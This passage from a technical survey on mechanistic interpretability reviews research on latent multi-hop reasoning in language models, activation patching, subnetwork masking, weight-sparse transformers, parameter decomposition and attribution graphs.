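| Llama 3, 1B | 72% | Llama 3, 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 74% | OLMo 2, 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap did not shrink between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which can write down $f(x)$ and read it back before answering. Part of the gap may also arise because models have to guess the task. When the prompts included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70B model came much closer to closing it.

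A model can correctly answer a question that depends on two facts without combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the correct answer, the United States, because it often appears near her name in the training text. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

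In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) made shortcuts less likely by chaining unrelated facts, for example by asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. These figures are plain accuracy, so they are lowered by failures to recall a single fact and aren't comparable with the gaps in the table. Gemini's figures are also less certain because Greenblatt had to use a workaround for its reasoning, which can't be switched off.

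Missing knowledge can't explain all of these failures. The best results came from adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no relevant facts, but they raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. In another test, the prompt included tables of all the facts needed for each step. When the prompt also repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly. Chaining facts from the prompt is apparently much easier for these models than chaining facts stored in their weights.

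Small models still fail many two-step questions even when they know the facts involved. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gave 20 such questions to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models knew nearly every fact but answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly. A typical mistake was to stop halfway, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for a birth year that depended on first identifying another person. Most models were close to random guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Even these transformers lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text came first.

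### Decoding the intermediate value

To see how a model reaches its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream partway through a run by the matrix that normally produces the final logits. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary at that layer. If "authentic" ranks near the top in the middle layers and "auténtico" outranks it in later layers, the model seems to have found the antonym before translating it.

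They scored each intermediate value by its reciprocal rank (1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second and so on) and took the highest score across layers and token positions. The intermediate value could be $f(x)$ or, in tasks where the steps can be reversed, $g(x)$. They analyzed the 3B model using only examples where it got every step right. Twelve tasks had at least ten such examples with a correct final answer.

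Khandelwal and Pavlick could easily decode the English antonym before the Spanish word appeared in nearly every correctly answered antonym example. They could decode the director's name before the birth year in almost none of the film examples. They call the first pattern compositional and the second direct. The pattern doesn't depend only on the kind of task, since adding 10 before doubling and adding 100 before doubling gave different signals.

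Of all the examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, which suggests that the model usually uses one mechanism or the other. But the scale exaggerates this split, because only ranks 3 to 10 fall between those scores. First and second place score at least 0.5, and eleventh place or lower scores below 0.1. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so most possible ranks score below 0.1.

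Across tasks, the strength of the signal accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). When all the tasks were combined, the intermediate value looked clearer in correct answers than in wrong ones, but Khandelwal and Pavlick think this mostly reflects which tasks were in each group. Within single tasks, the model often had a strong signal for $f(x)$ and still got the final answer wrong. For example, it could find an antonym but fail to translate it. It could also give a director's birth year with no sign of having identified the director.

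"Direct" here only means that the logit lens did not detect the intermediate value. The logit lens can find a director's name if the model represents it in roughly the form it would use to write that name next, but the model could represent and use the director in some other form.

### Replacing the intermediate value

Decoding a value doesn't show that the model uses it, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also patched activations between tasks that share a step. Suppose that in the source run the model finds the opposite of "philosophical", which is "practical", and translates it into German as "praktisch". In the target run, it finds the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus". They took the source activation where the intermediate value was most decodable and inserted it into the target run. If this activation carries "practical" and the rest of the target run translates it into Spanish, the model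 should favour "práctico".

For antonym examples with a strong signal in the target run, the average changes were as follows. The words illustrate each type of answer.

| Answer | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Target's original answer | "auténtico" | −0.95 |
| Target's antonym in the source's language | "authentisch" | −0.40 |
| Source's antonym in the target's language | "práctico" | +0.20 |
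| Source's original answer | "praktisch" | +0.24 |

The scores are probably reciprocal ranks, because probabilities could not fall by 0.95 and 0.40 at once. The rise for "práctico" is evidence that the model uses the intermediate value, since neither run would normally give that answer. But "práctico" rose much less than "auténtico" fell, and slightly less than "praktisch" rose. The patch therefore removed the original answer much more reliably than it produced the answer a two-step algorithm predicts. It also carried information about German, or the German answer itself.

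Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the experiment on target examples with a weak signal (0.2 or lower), and the results differed clearly from those for strong-signal examples. In the two tasks about products and their companies, for instance, patching had larger effects on the strong-signal examples, though these effects were still smaller than those for antonyms. Patches between the two arithmetic tasks mainly promoted the source's final answer, so they may not have carried an intermediate value.

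These results support the distinction between the two mechanisms, but the evidence for the compositional one is stronger. The experimenters chose where to insert the patch by looking at examples with a strong signal. If a "direct" example had its intermediate value at a different layer or position, the patch could have missed it.

### Questions with more than two steps

If a model works through a question one step at a time, each intermediate entity should become decodable before anything that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. To decode the entities, they inserted an activation into a separate prompt and let the model generate text from it. They then recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in that text.

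In Llama 3, the intermediate entity appeared before the answer on two-step questions, as expected. The entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the subject's last token, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve many facts related to the words in the question, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers then selects among them.

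An answer that appears early is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of steps, but it doesn't show that the model skips the steps. The model could guess early from associations and also work through the steps in order. Still, most earlier evidence for step-by-step processing came from two-step questions, and these results are a reason not to generalize from that evidence to longer chains.

### Subnetworks for separate subtasks

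In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether networks use different weights for different subtasks. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one version, three pictures each showed two shapes, one inside the other and touching it. In the fourth, the shapes were not touching, or neither was inside the other. A network could learn separate detectors for "inside" and "contact", or a single template for the combination.

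To look for separate detectors, they froze the trained weights $w$ and learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The weights that remain form a subnetwork. Choosing directly between 0 and 1 for millions of weights is infeasible, so they gave each weight an adjustable number $s$ and minimised

$$L\big(w \odot \sigma(\beta s)\big) + \lambda \,\lVert \sigma(\beta s) \rVert_1$$

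Here $L$ is the error on one subtask, such as "inside" regardless of contact, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own mask value. The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, and raising $\beta$ during training pushes them towards one end or the other. The second term favours small subnetworks. If the network has a separate detector for "inside", its mask should give this pattern:

| | Odd picture differs in "inside" | Odd picture differs in "contact" |
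|---|---|---|
| Keep only the "inside" subnetwork | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
| Remove the "inside" subnetwork | Low accuracy | High accuracy |

If the network has only a combined template, accuracy should be about the same in both columns.

Lepori and colleagues tested two image architectures, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, on three pairs of subtasks drawn from "inside", "contact" and the number of shapes. They left out a vision transformer because it never learned these tasks well enough. They also tested a four-layer BERT on sentences, where the subtasks were to find the grammatical number of the subject and of the verb, or of a pronoun and the noun it refers to.

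The subnetworks did better on their own subtask than on the other one in all 16 combinations of architecture, task and subtask, but removing them had a statistically significant effect in only eight. In ResNet50, for example, "contact" seemed to have its own subnetwork when the other subtask was counting shapes, but counting was spread more widely. Pretraining made separate subnetworks more consistent in BERT but made no clear difference in the image networks.

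### Does a mask find a function or create one?

A mask can produce a function that the full network never computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers in one step, $y = a + b + c$. Setting the weight on $c$ to zero leaves a subnetwork that computes $a + b$, and setting the weight on $a$ to zero instead leaves one that computes $b + c$. The full network computes neither sum separately. The removal test doesn't detect this, because removing the weights on $a$ and $b$ leaves $c$ intact, just as it would in a network with a separate part for $a + b$.

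Large networks have far more possible masks. To mask all of their BERT, Lepori and colleagues had to decide whether to keep each of 12.8 million weights, so they also trained masks on networks with random weights. Even in the random networks, they found subnetworks that did one subtask better than the other, so passing the "keep" test is weak evidence of what a network learned.

The removal test was more informative. Removing a subnetwork from a random ResNet50 reduced accuracy to chance on both subtasks, and removing one from a random BERT often reduced accuracy on the wrong subtask. Trained BERT models differed significantly from random ones on all four subtasks, but trained ResNet50 models did so on only three of six.

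This control somewhat favours the trained networks. For each mask, Lepori and colleagues chose the settings that gave the largest removal effect in the predicted direction on validation data. They then reused those settings on the random networks, without searching for the best settings for random weights.

They also trained three masks for the same subtask in one ResNet50 to see whether the masks agreed. For each layer, they divided the number of weights that all three masks kept by the number that at least one kept. This overlap was 0.96–0.99 for "inside" but only 0.13–0.52 for the number of shapes. The "inside" subnetwork is thus fairly well defined in this network, while several different sets of weights can be used for counting.

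Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found that a subnetwork can do much better than the network it came from. They trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In one test, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model translated 47% of these sentences correctly, and a subnetwork translated 91%. In another test, the phrases described subjects, and accuracy was 0% for the full model and 57% for a subnetwork.

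Kumon and Yanaka interpret this as an ability already present in part of the model. But they trained the masks on sentences of the new type, so the masks could have learned part of the solution. To find out what the indirect-object subnetwork used, they erased grammatical information from its activations. Erasing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy to almost zero, but erasing the grammatical links between words did not. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on grammar and partly on a non-compositional shortcut. So a subnetwork may succeed on new combinations without following the rules that define them.

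### Reusing subnetworks

The evidence that a subnetwork computes one part of a task would be stronger if the subnetwork still worked when the parts were combined in new ways. According to Lepori and colleagues, Csordás and others found in 2021 that a network trained on addition and multiplication had a separate subnetwork for each, but that subnetworks for one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on other portions.

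Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, got better results with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They trained a network with three hidden layers to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same two inputs. To find the subnetwork for each calculation, they removed one weight at a time, measured how much each answer changed, and kept the weights with the largest effects, rather than training masks. Each subnetwork did well on its own calculation and worse on the others. With the penalty, the weights in the last hidden layer became much more specialised, while earlier layers still contributed to several calculations.

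They then connected the subnetworks without retraining. One arrangement computed $a+b$ and passed the result, along with $a$, to the multiplication subnetwork. Another computed $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and passed both to the addition subnetwork. With strong enough penalties, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network on $a(a+b)$.

This shows that the subnetworks can be reused, but not that the original network combines them. Two different arrangements worked equally well, so we can't tell from their success which one the network uses. The network probably uses neither, because it produces all five answers in a single pass, whereas Shi and colleagues converted each subnetwork's output to binary digits and fed it back in as a new input.

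In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) used learned masks to split classifiers into smaller parts, each responsible for certain classes. They required the parts to differ from one another and to reproduce the full model's decisions on borderline inputs, where a small change would alter the predicted class. Language transformers mostly met this standard, but image models often did not. Because the parts correspond to possible answers rather than steps in the computation, a classifier could meet the standard without computing any intermediate value.

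### What predicts a match with the task?

The form $g(f(x))$ doesn't determine how a network computes the answer, because the same model can use different mechanisms for tasks of that form. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the geometry of a model's word vectors predicts which mechanism it uses. For each task, they looked for a single vector $t$ such that

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + t$$

where $e_x$ is the average input vector for the tokens of $x$, and $u$ is the output vector for the first token of the answer. If this approximation is good, the model could get from question to answer by adding roughly the same vector every time, with no need for $f(x)$. Across the 12 tasks, a better fit went with a weaker signal for the intermediate value, with an $r^2$ of 0.65. In four other models, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

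The link is less certain than these figures suggest. With a different decoding method, $r^2$ fell to 0.30. Three of the 12 tasks are the same antonym task in different languages. The fit may also partly measure how similar a task's answers are to one another. Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", so the first tokens of the birth years have few possible values, and $t$ could fit well just by pointing towards a typical one. The fit for the second step alone, which has the same answers, gave an $r^2$ of 0.51, compared with 0.02 for the first step, which is consistent with this explanation.

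Training data gives a more direct explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them in two-step questions. Suppose Ann works for Acme and Acme is in Paris. The model learned to answer new questions like "Where is Ann's employer?" if the fact about Acme's location had appeared as the second step of other questions. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however well the model had learned both facts.

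Patching helped to show why. By layer 5, the model represented the intermediate entity (Acme). Zhang and colleagues replaced the activation representing Acme with one from a different fact that also leads to Acme. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model increasingly answered correctly after the swap, and its accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. It had learned to represent Acme similarly whichever fact led to it, and later layers could use that representation.

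The failures instead occurred because the upper layers never learned to look up Acme's location from an internal representation of Acme. When the model processes "Acme is in Paris" on its own, the lower layers already retrieve "Paris", so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers on single facts presented as internal activations. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially, even though this extra training included no two-step questions.

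In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues report a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, the models' accuracy on those questions reached 97–100%, but their accuracy on two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born, stayed at about 1%. When the training text also included two-step statements about some of the people, accuracy on two-step questions about those people rose to as much as 76%. It never exceeded 2% for people who appeared only in single-fact biographies.

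The 76% may not reflect composition, because training on two-step statements lets a model store the combined fact directly. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1–2%, and statements that named the intermediate person did not help on their own. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training. One possible reason is that training on ordinary text had already required them to use the real fact as a step towards something else.

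Architecture matters too. In a standard transformer, a fact that the lower layers can retrieve may be unavailable to the upper layers, because each layer has its own weights. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model processed its intermediate result with the same weights that had processed the original input. This version answered two-step questions reliably even when the second fact had appeared only on its own. Sharing weights makes it easier for the network to follow the task's two steps, but the steps no longer have separate subnetworks.

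## Can networks be built or decomposed so that their parts match their causal structure?

Sharing weights between layers helped a network follow a task's two steps, but researchers still had to find where in the network each step took place. To make this easier, they can build or train a network so that its parts have a simple causal structure from the start, or they can divide an existing network into better parts than layers, heads and neurons.

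### Compiling a program into weights

Researchers rarely know how a trained network works, so they have little to check an explanation against. *Tracr* (2023) addresses this with the compiler mentioned earlier, which writes a known program directly into a transformer's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and feedforward blocks can do.

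The program for finding the share of x's, for example, marks each character with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler decides where each value goes, so researchers know which components compute it and can check whether a circuit-finding method finds them. Even so, Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit for this program depends on the type of ablation.

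Compiled networks are also unrealistic. *Tracr* acknowledges that they are less efficient and expressive than real transformers, and that no one is likely to ever compile a full language model. A method that fails on a compiled network is probably flawed, but one that succeeds may still fail on the messier weights that training produces.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Interchange intervention training produces more realistic test cases. It takes the interchange intervention, which swaps an intermediate value between two runs, and turns it into a training objective. Let $S$ be a variable in the algorithm $H$, and let $N$ be the group of activations that should carry it in the network $L_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For pairs of base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$, training minimises

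$$\sum_{(b,s)} \ell\Big(L_\theta\big(b \mid do(N = N_\theta(s))\big),\ H\big(b \mid do(S = S(s))\big)\Big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. In the earlier example, where $S = a + b$ and the output is $S + c$, swapping $S$ from (2, 4, 7) into (1, 2, 3) should give 9. If the network outputs 7, because $N$ carries only $a$, training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Distributed alignment search uses the same kind of error to look for a variable in a finished network, whereas interchange intervention training puts one there.

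A network can reach zero error on this objective and still contain misleading parts. Suppose it computes

$$y = N + c + m_1 - m_2$$

where $N$ carries $a + b$, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ both equal $a$. Every swap of $N$ gives the right answer, but changing $m_1$ alone changes $y$, although the algorithm has no such variable. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore uses a stricter version, which also trains components outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. It provides 85 transformers trained to follow Tracr programs, along with one that follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit and has 6 layers of 4 heads.

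We know the structure of these models only in as much detail as the algorithm specifies. As in the earlier tests, a head that should carry $a + b$ could pass every swap test by storing $a$ and $b$ separately. The method also requires writing down the algorithm first, which nobody can do for language in general.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, simplified a network's structure without specifying which algorithm it should use. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

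A zero weight between two neurons is a missing arrow in the network's computation graph, so the first neuron has no direct effect on the second, whatever the input. When each neuron has only a few connections, training is also less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node here is small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The resulting circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models (models without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network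 intact badly damaged performance on its task.

The simplest circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. The first feedforward block computes two values at the opening quote. One is positive for either type of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first value as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening quote, copies its type and raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

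The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly trace the circuit from the weights alone. Tracing is harder for more complex tasks. A circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two uses six channels with 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues left out other components with another 1,217 connections.

The bracket circuit did lead to successful predictions. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far to estimate how deeply lists are nested. If this is right, a long list should lower the average and make the model omit the second closing bracket, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it add one too many. Both errors occurred in the full, unpruned model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

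Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem in November 2026. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train special models as a drawback the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

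*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

Understanding a sparse model doesn't automatically explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and translated that change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote after a double one. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead makes existing models sparser through further training. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits shared only about 40–50% overlap with the original ones, so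 the extra training had partly changed how the model worked.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Even in a sparse model, the pruned circuit may not show how the full model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories. These models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found, but those circuits failed several checks.

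One check used a nonsense task that the model had no reason to learn: continuing sentences such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he".

Other circuits used the model's parts differently than the full model did. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word and relied on values that were close to zero except at names. Some nodes also responded to different things after pruning.

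The clearest failure was on new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The training examples always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it chose correctly in 81% of cases when both names had the same gender. But pruning often found a circuit that used only the shortcut and was almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences. The circuit it found varied with the random starting point.

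These results are a problem for the pruning method, but not necessarily for sparse training. The replication also set discarded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. But with averages, a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had around 100 nodes.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that if any nodes may be removed from a large network, the effects of the removals can cancel in just the way needed to produce the right answer. The suggested remedy is to restore whichever combination of discarded nodes does the most damage. If the circuit still works, the discarded nodes probably don't matter.

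### Splitting weights into simple pieces

Goodfire, an interpretability company, builds this test into the search for a network's parts. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), leaves the original network unchanged and rewrites its weights as a sum of simpler pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:
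$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$
Each subcomponent reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train a second network to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance, $g_c$, at each token. A value of 1 means that the original network needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it doesn't.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. An essential subcomponent stays as it is, while an unimportant one may stay, shrink or disappear.
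4. Choose these multipliers in two ways: at random, and by searching for the combination that changes the network's output the most.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the output stays close to the original in both cases. At the same time, penalise large importance values, subcomponents that many inputs need, and a large remainder.

The search in step 4 makes the test adversarial. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would accept both as unimportant. Removing only the first lowers the logit by 5. VPD therefore has to count both as important, which is correct because the output depends on each.

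The same requirement rules out a decomposition that memorises answers. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for each input, which produces the right output on that input, and treat all the other pieces as unimportant there. This would work if the other pieces were always left out, but the search brings some of them back, and they corrupt the output.

### What the pieces show in a language model

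Goodfire's researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and just under 10,000 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at each token, about 2% of those in use. Allowing two or four times as many did not increase the number in use, which suggests that the method isn't just splitting the model into ever finer pieces.

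The subcomponents don't fully reproduce the model. The original model's average prediction error was 2.71. The error rose to 2.84 when the multipliers were random, and to 3.02 when the researchers kept only the subcomponents with importance above 0.5. The original model had reached an error of 3.02 after 8% of its training compute.

The adversarial results were worse. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the output probabilities moved from the original. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, but 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents strongly affect the output.

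The researchers looked for the subcomponents that lead the model to predict "her" after "lost" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", once with the adversarial test and once without it. The table shows the probability of "her" when the multipliers were the importance values themselves, random values, or adversarial values. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

| Subcomponents selected | Importance values | Random | Adversarial |
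|---|---|---|---|
| 150, with the adversarial test | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6, without it | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. Four of its parts carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two detect a verb that is likely to precede an object pronoun. The six parts can produce "her" on their own, but they leave out whatever suppresses other predictions in the full model. The 150-part circuit is much more robust, but it isn't complete either, since the probability of "her" still falls under adversarial multipliers. With the unimportant parts removed, both circuits favour "her" more strongly than the full model does.

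VPD can also find parts that span several attention heads. In layer 1, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while ablating others had little effect. Composition scores can't isolate a mechanism like this because they compare the weights of whole heads.

To test whether such parts are useful for editing, the researchers chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would predict "o" next, for a surprised face. The edit worked, with limited side effects on other text. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, and the researchers had picked a case in which the relevant subcomponents were unusually specialised.

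It is also unclear how strict the adversarial test should be. If it is too weak, explanations of separate inputs may not combine into an explanation of the whole network. If it is too strong, the search can exploit small random interactions and reject a decomposition that most people would consider correct. Goodfire's researchers suggest requiring that a decomposition be robust to the ablations someone might want to perform.

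### Attribution graphs

To find better parts, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the feedforward blocks. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate these blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward outputs at that layer and every later one.

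To study one prompt, researchers run the original model and keep its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real blocks, so the replacement matches the original exactly on this prompt. Apart from constants, the input to any feature $t$ is then a simple sum:

$$z_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, error term or input token, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation adds to the input of $t$. Each term is an edge in the attribution graph. If one feature has activation 2 and weight 0.5, and another has activation 3 and weight −0.2, their edges are 1 and −0.6, and $z_t$ is 0.4. Without the first feature, $z_t$ would be −0.6, so $t$ would switch off if it needs a positive input.

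The graph's predictions are about the replacement model, so researchers test them in the original model. They suppress or strengthen a feature's direction and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds the graphs and runs these tests.

The replacement can differ from the original in several ways. Error terms stand for computation that the features failed to capture, so a path that begins at an error term has no explanation. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by breaking attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Gao and colleagues object that the results are usually still complicated because several heads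 share the work, and that the connections between features are too noisy to interpret without choosing a particular prompt.

A replacement can also give the right outputs through the wrong steps. Suppose the original network checks whether three inputs, each 0 or 1, are all 1. Its first layer computes $u$ and its second computes $y$:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + x_3 - 1)$$

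A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce $u$ correctly but add another first-layer feature,

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

that writes the second layer's output directly. Both versions give the right answer for all eight inputs, but the graph now has a path from $v$ to $y$ and none from $u$ to $y$. In the original network, setting $u$ to 0 when all the inputs are 1 changes $y$ from 1 to 0.

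*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this kind of error in a toy model with a known mechanism, where transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Testing only the connections in the graph might not reveal the error. In the example, changing an input has the predicted effect, and so does removing what $v$ writes to the output. Researchers also need to test connections that are absent from the graph, such as the one from $u$.

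VPD avoids this problem because its subcomponents add up to the original weights, and every combination of them is a valid setting of the original network. Goodfire's researchers also use attribution graphs to trace how the subcomponents interact. They point out that such a graph is only a partial explanation, because it shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt but can't be used to compute the model's output on a new one.

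The two approaches are also hard to rank. With their usual training objectives, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders for a given number of active parts. VPD had no clear advantage when Goodfire's researchers compared the methods on matching objectives, although its performance depended less on the objective it was trained on. A third option is to keep the original neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits of feedforward neurons can be as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, which would remove one reason to replace the neurons.

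### Scoring a decomposition by its length

With several ways to divide up the same network, researchers need some way to choose between them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the decomposition with the shortest description, as long as it is faithful enough. They measure length in bits and divide it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L(f)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{int}}}_{\text{interpretation}}$$

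$L(D)$ is the description length for how the components connect, $L(f)$ for what one component computes, and $L_{\text{int}}$ for how the components relate to concepts that people understand.

For example, suppose a network takes eight yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. Listing its answer to every possible input takes $2^8 = 256$ bits. If the network combines the first four inputs into one bit, the last four into another, and then those two bits into the answer, the three smaller tables take only $16 + 16 + 4 = 36$ bits. The tables have ten inputs in total, so if specifying where each one comes from takes 4 bits, describing the connections takes another 40. The total is 76 bits, still far below 256.

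Dividing the network further doesn't always help, because the best decomposition balances simple parts against simple wiring. For example, replacing one of the 16-bit tables with three 4-bit tables would save 4 bits, but the two extra connections would add 8.

A shorter representation may also be harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues prove that it shortens the whole description only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the number needed for interpretation. That number depends on the reader, so they suggest a coding scheme that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people find easy to interpret. Compression would then guarantee a better explanation, but only if the scheme correctly reflects what people find easy to interpret.

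The result also depends on how one measures faithfulness. The misleading circuits from sparse models were small and gave the right outputs on their training examples, so they would score well on a measure based only on those outputs. Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, and they note that one has to measure this under interventions to support causal claims. They leave automating the search to future work.

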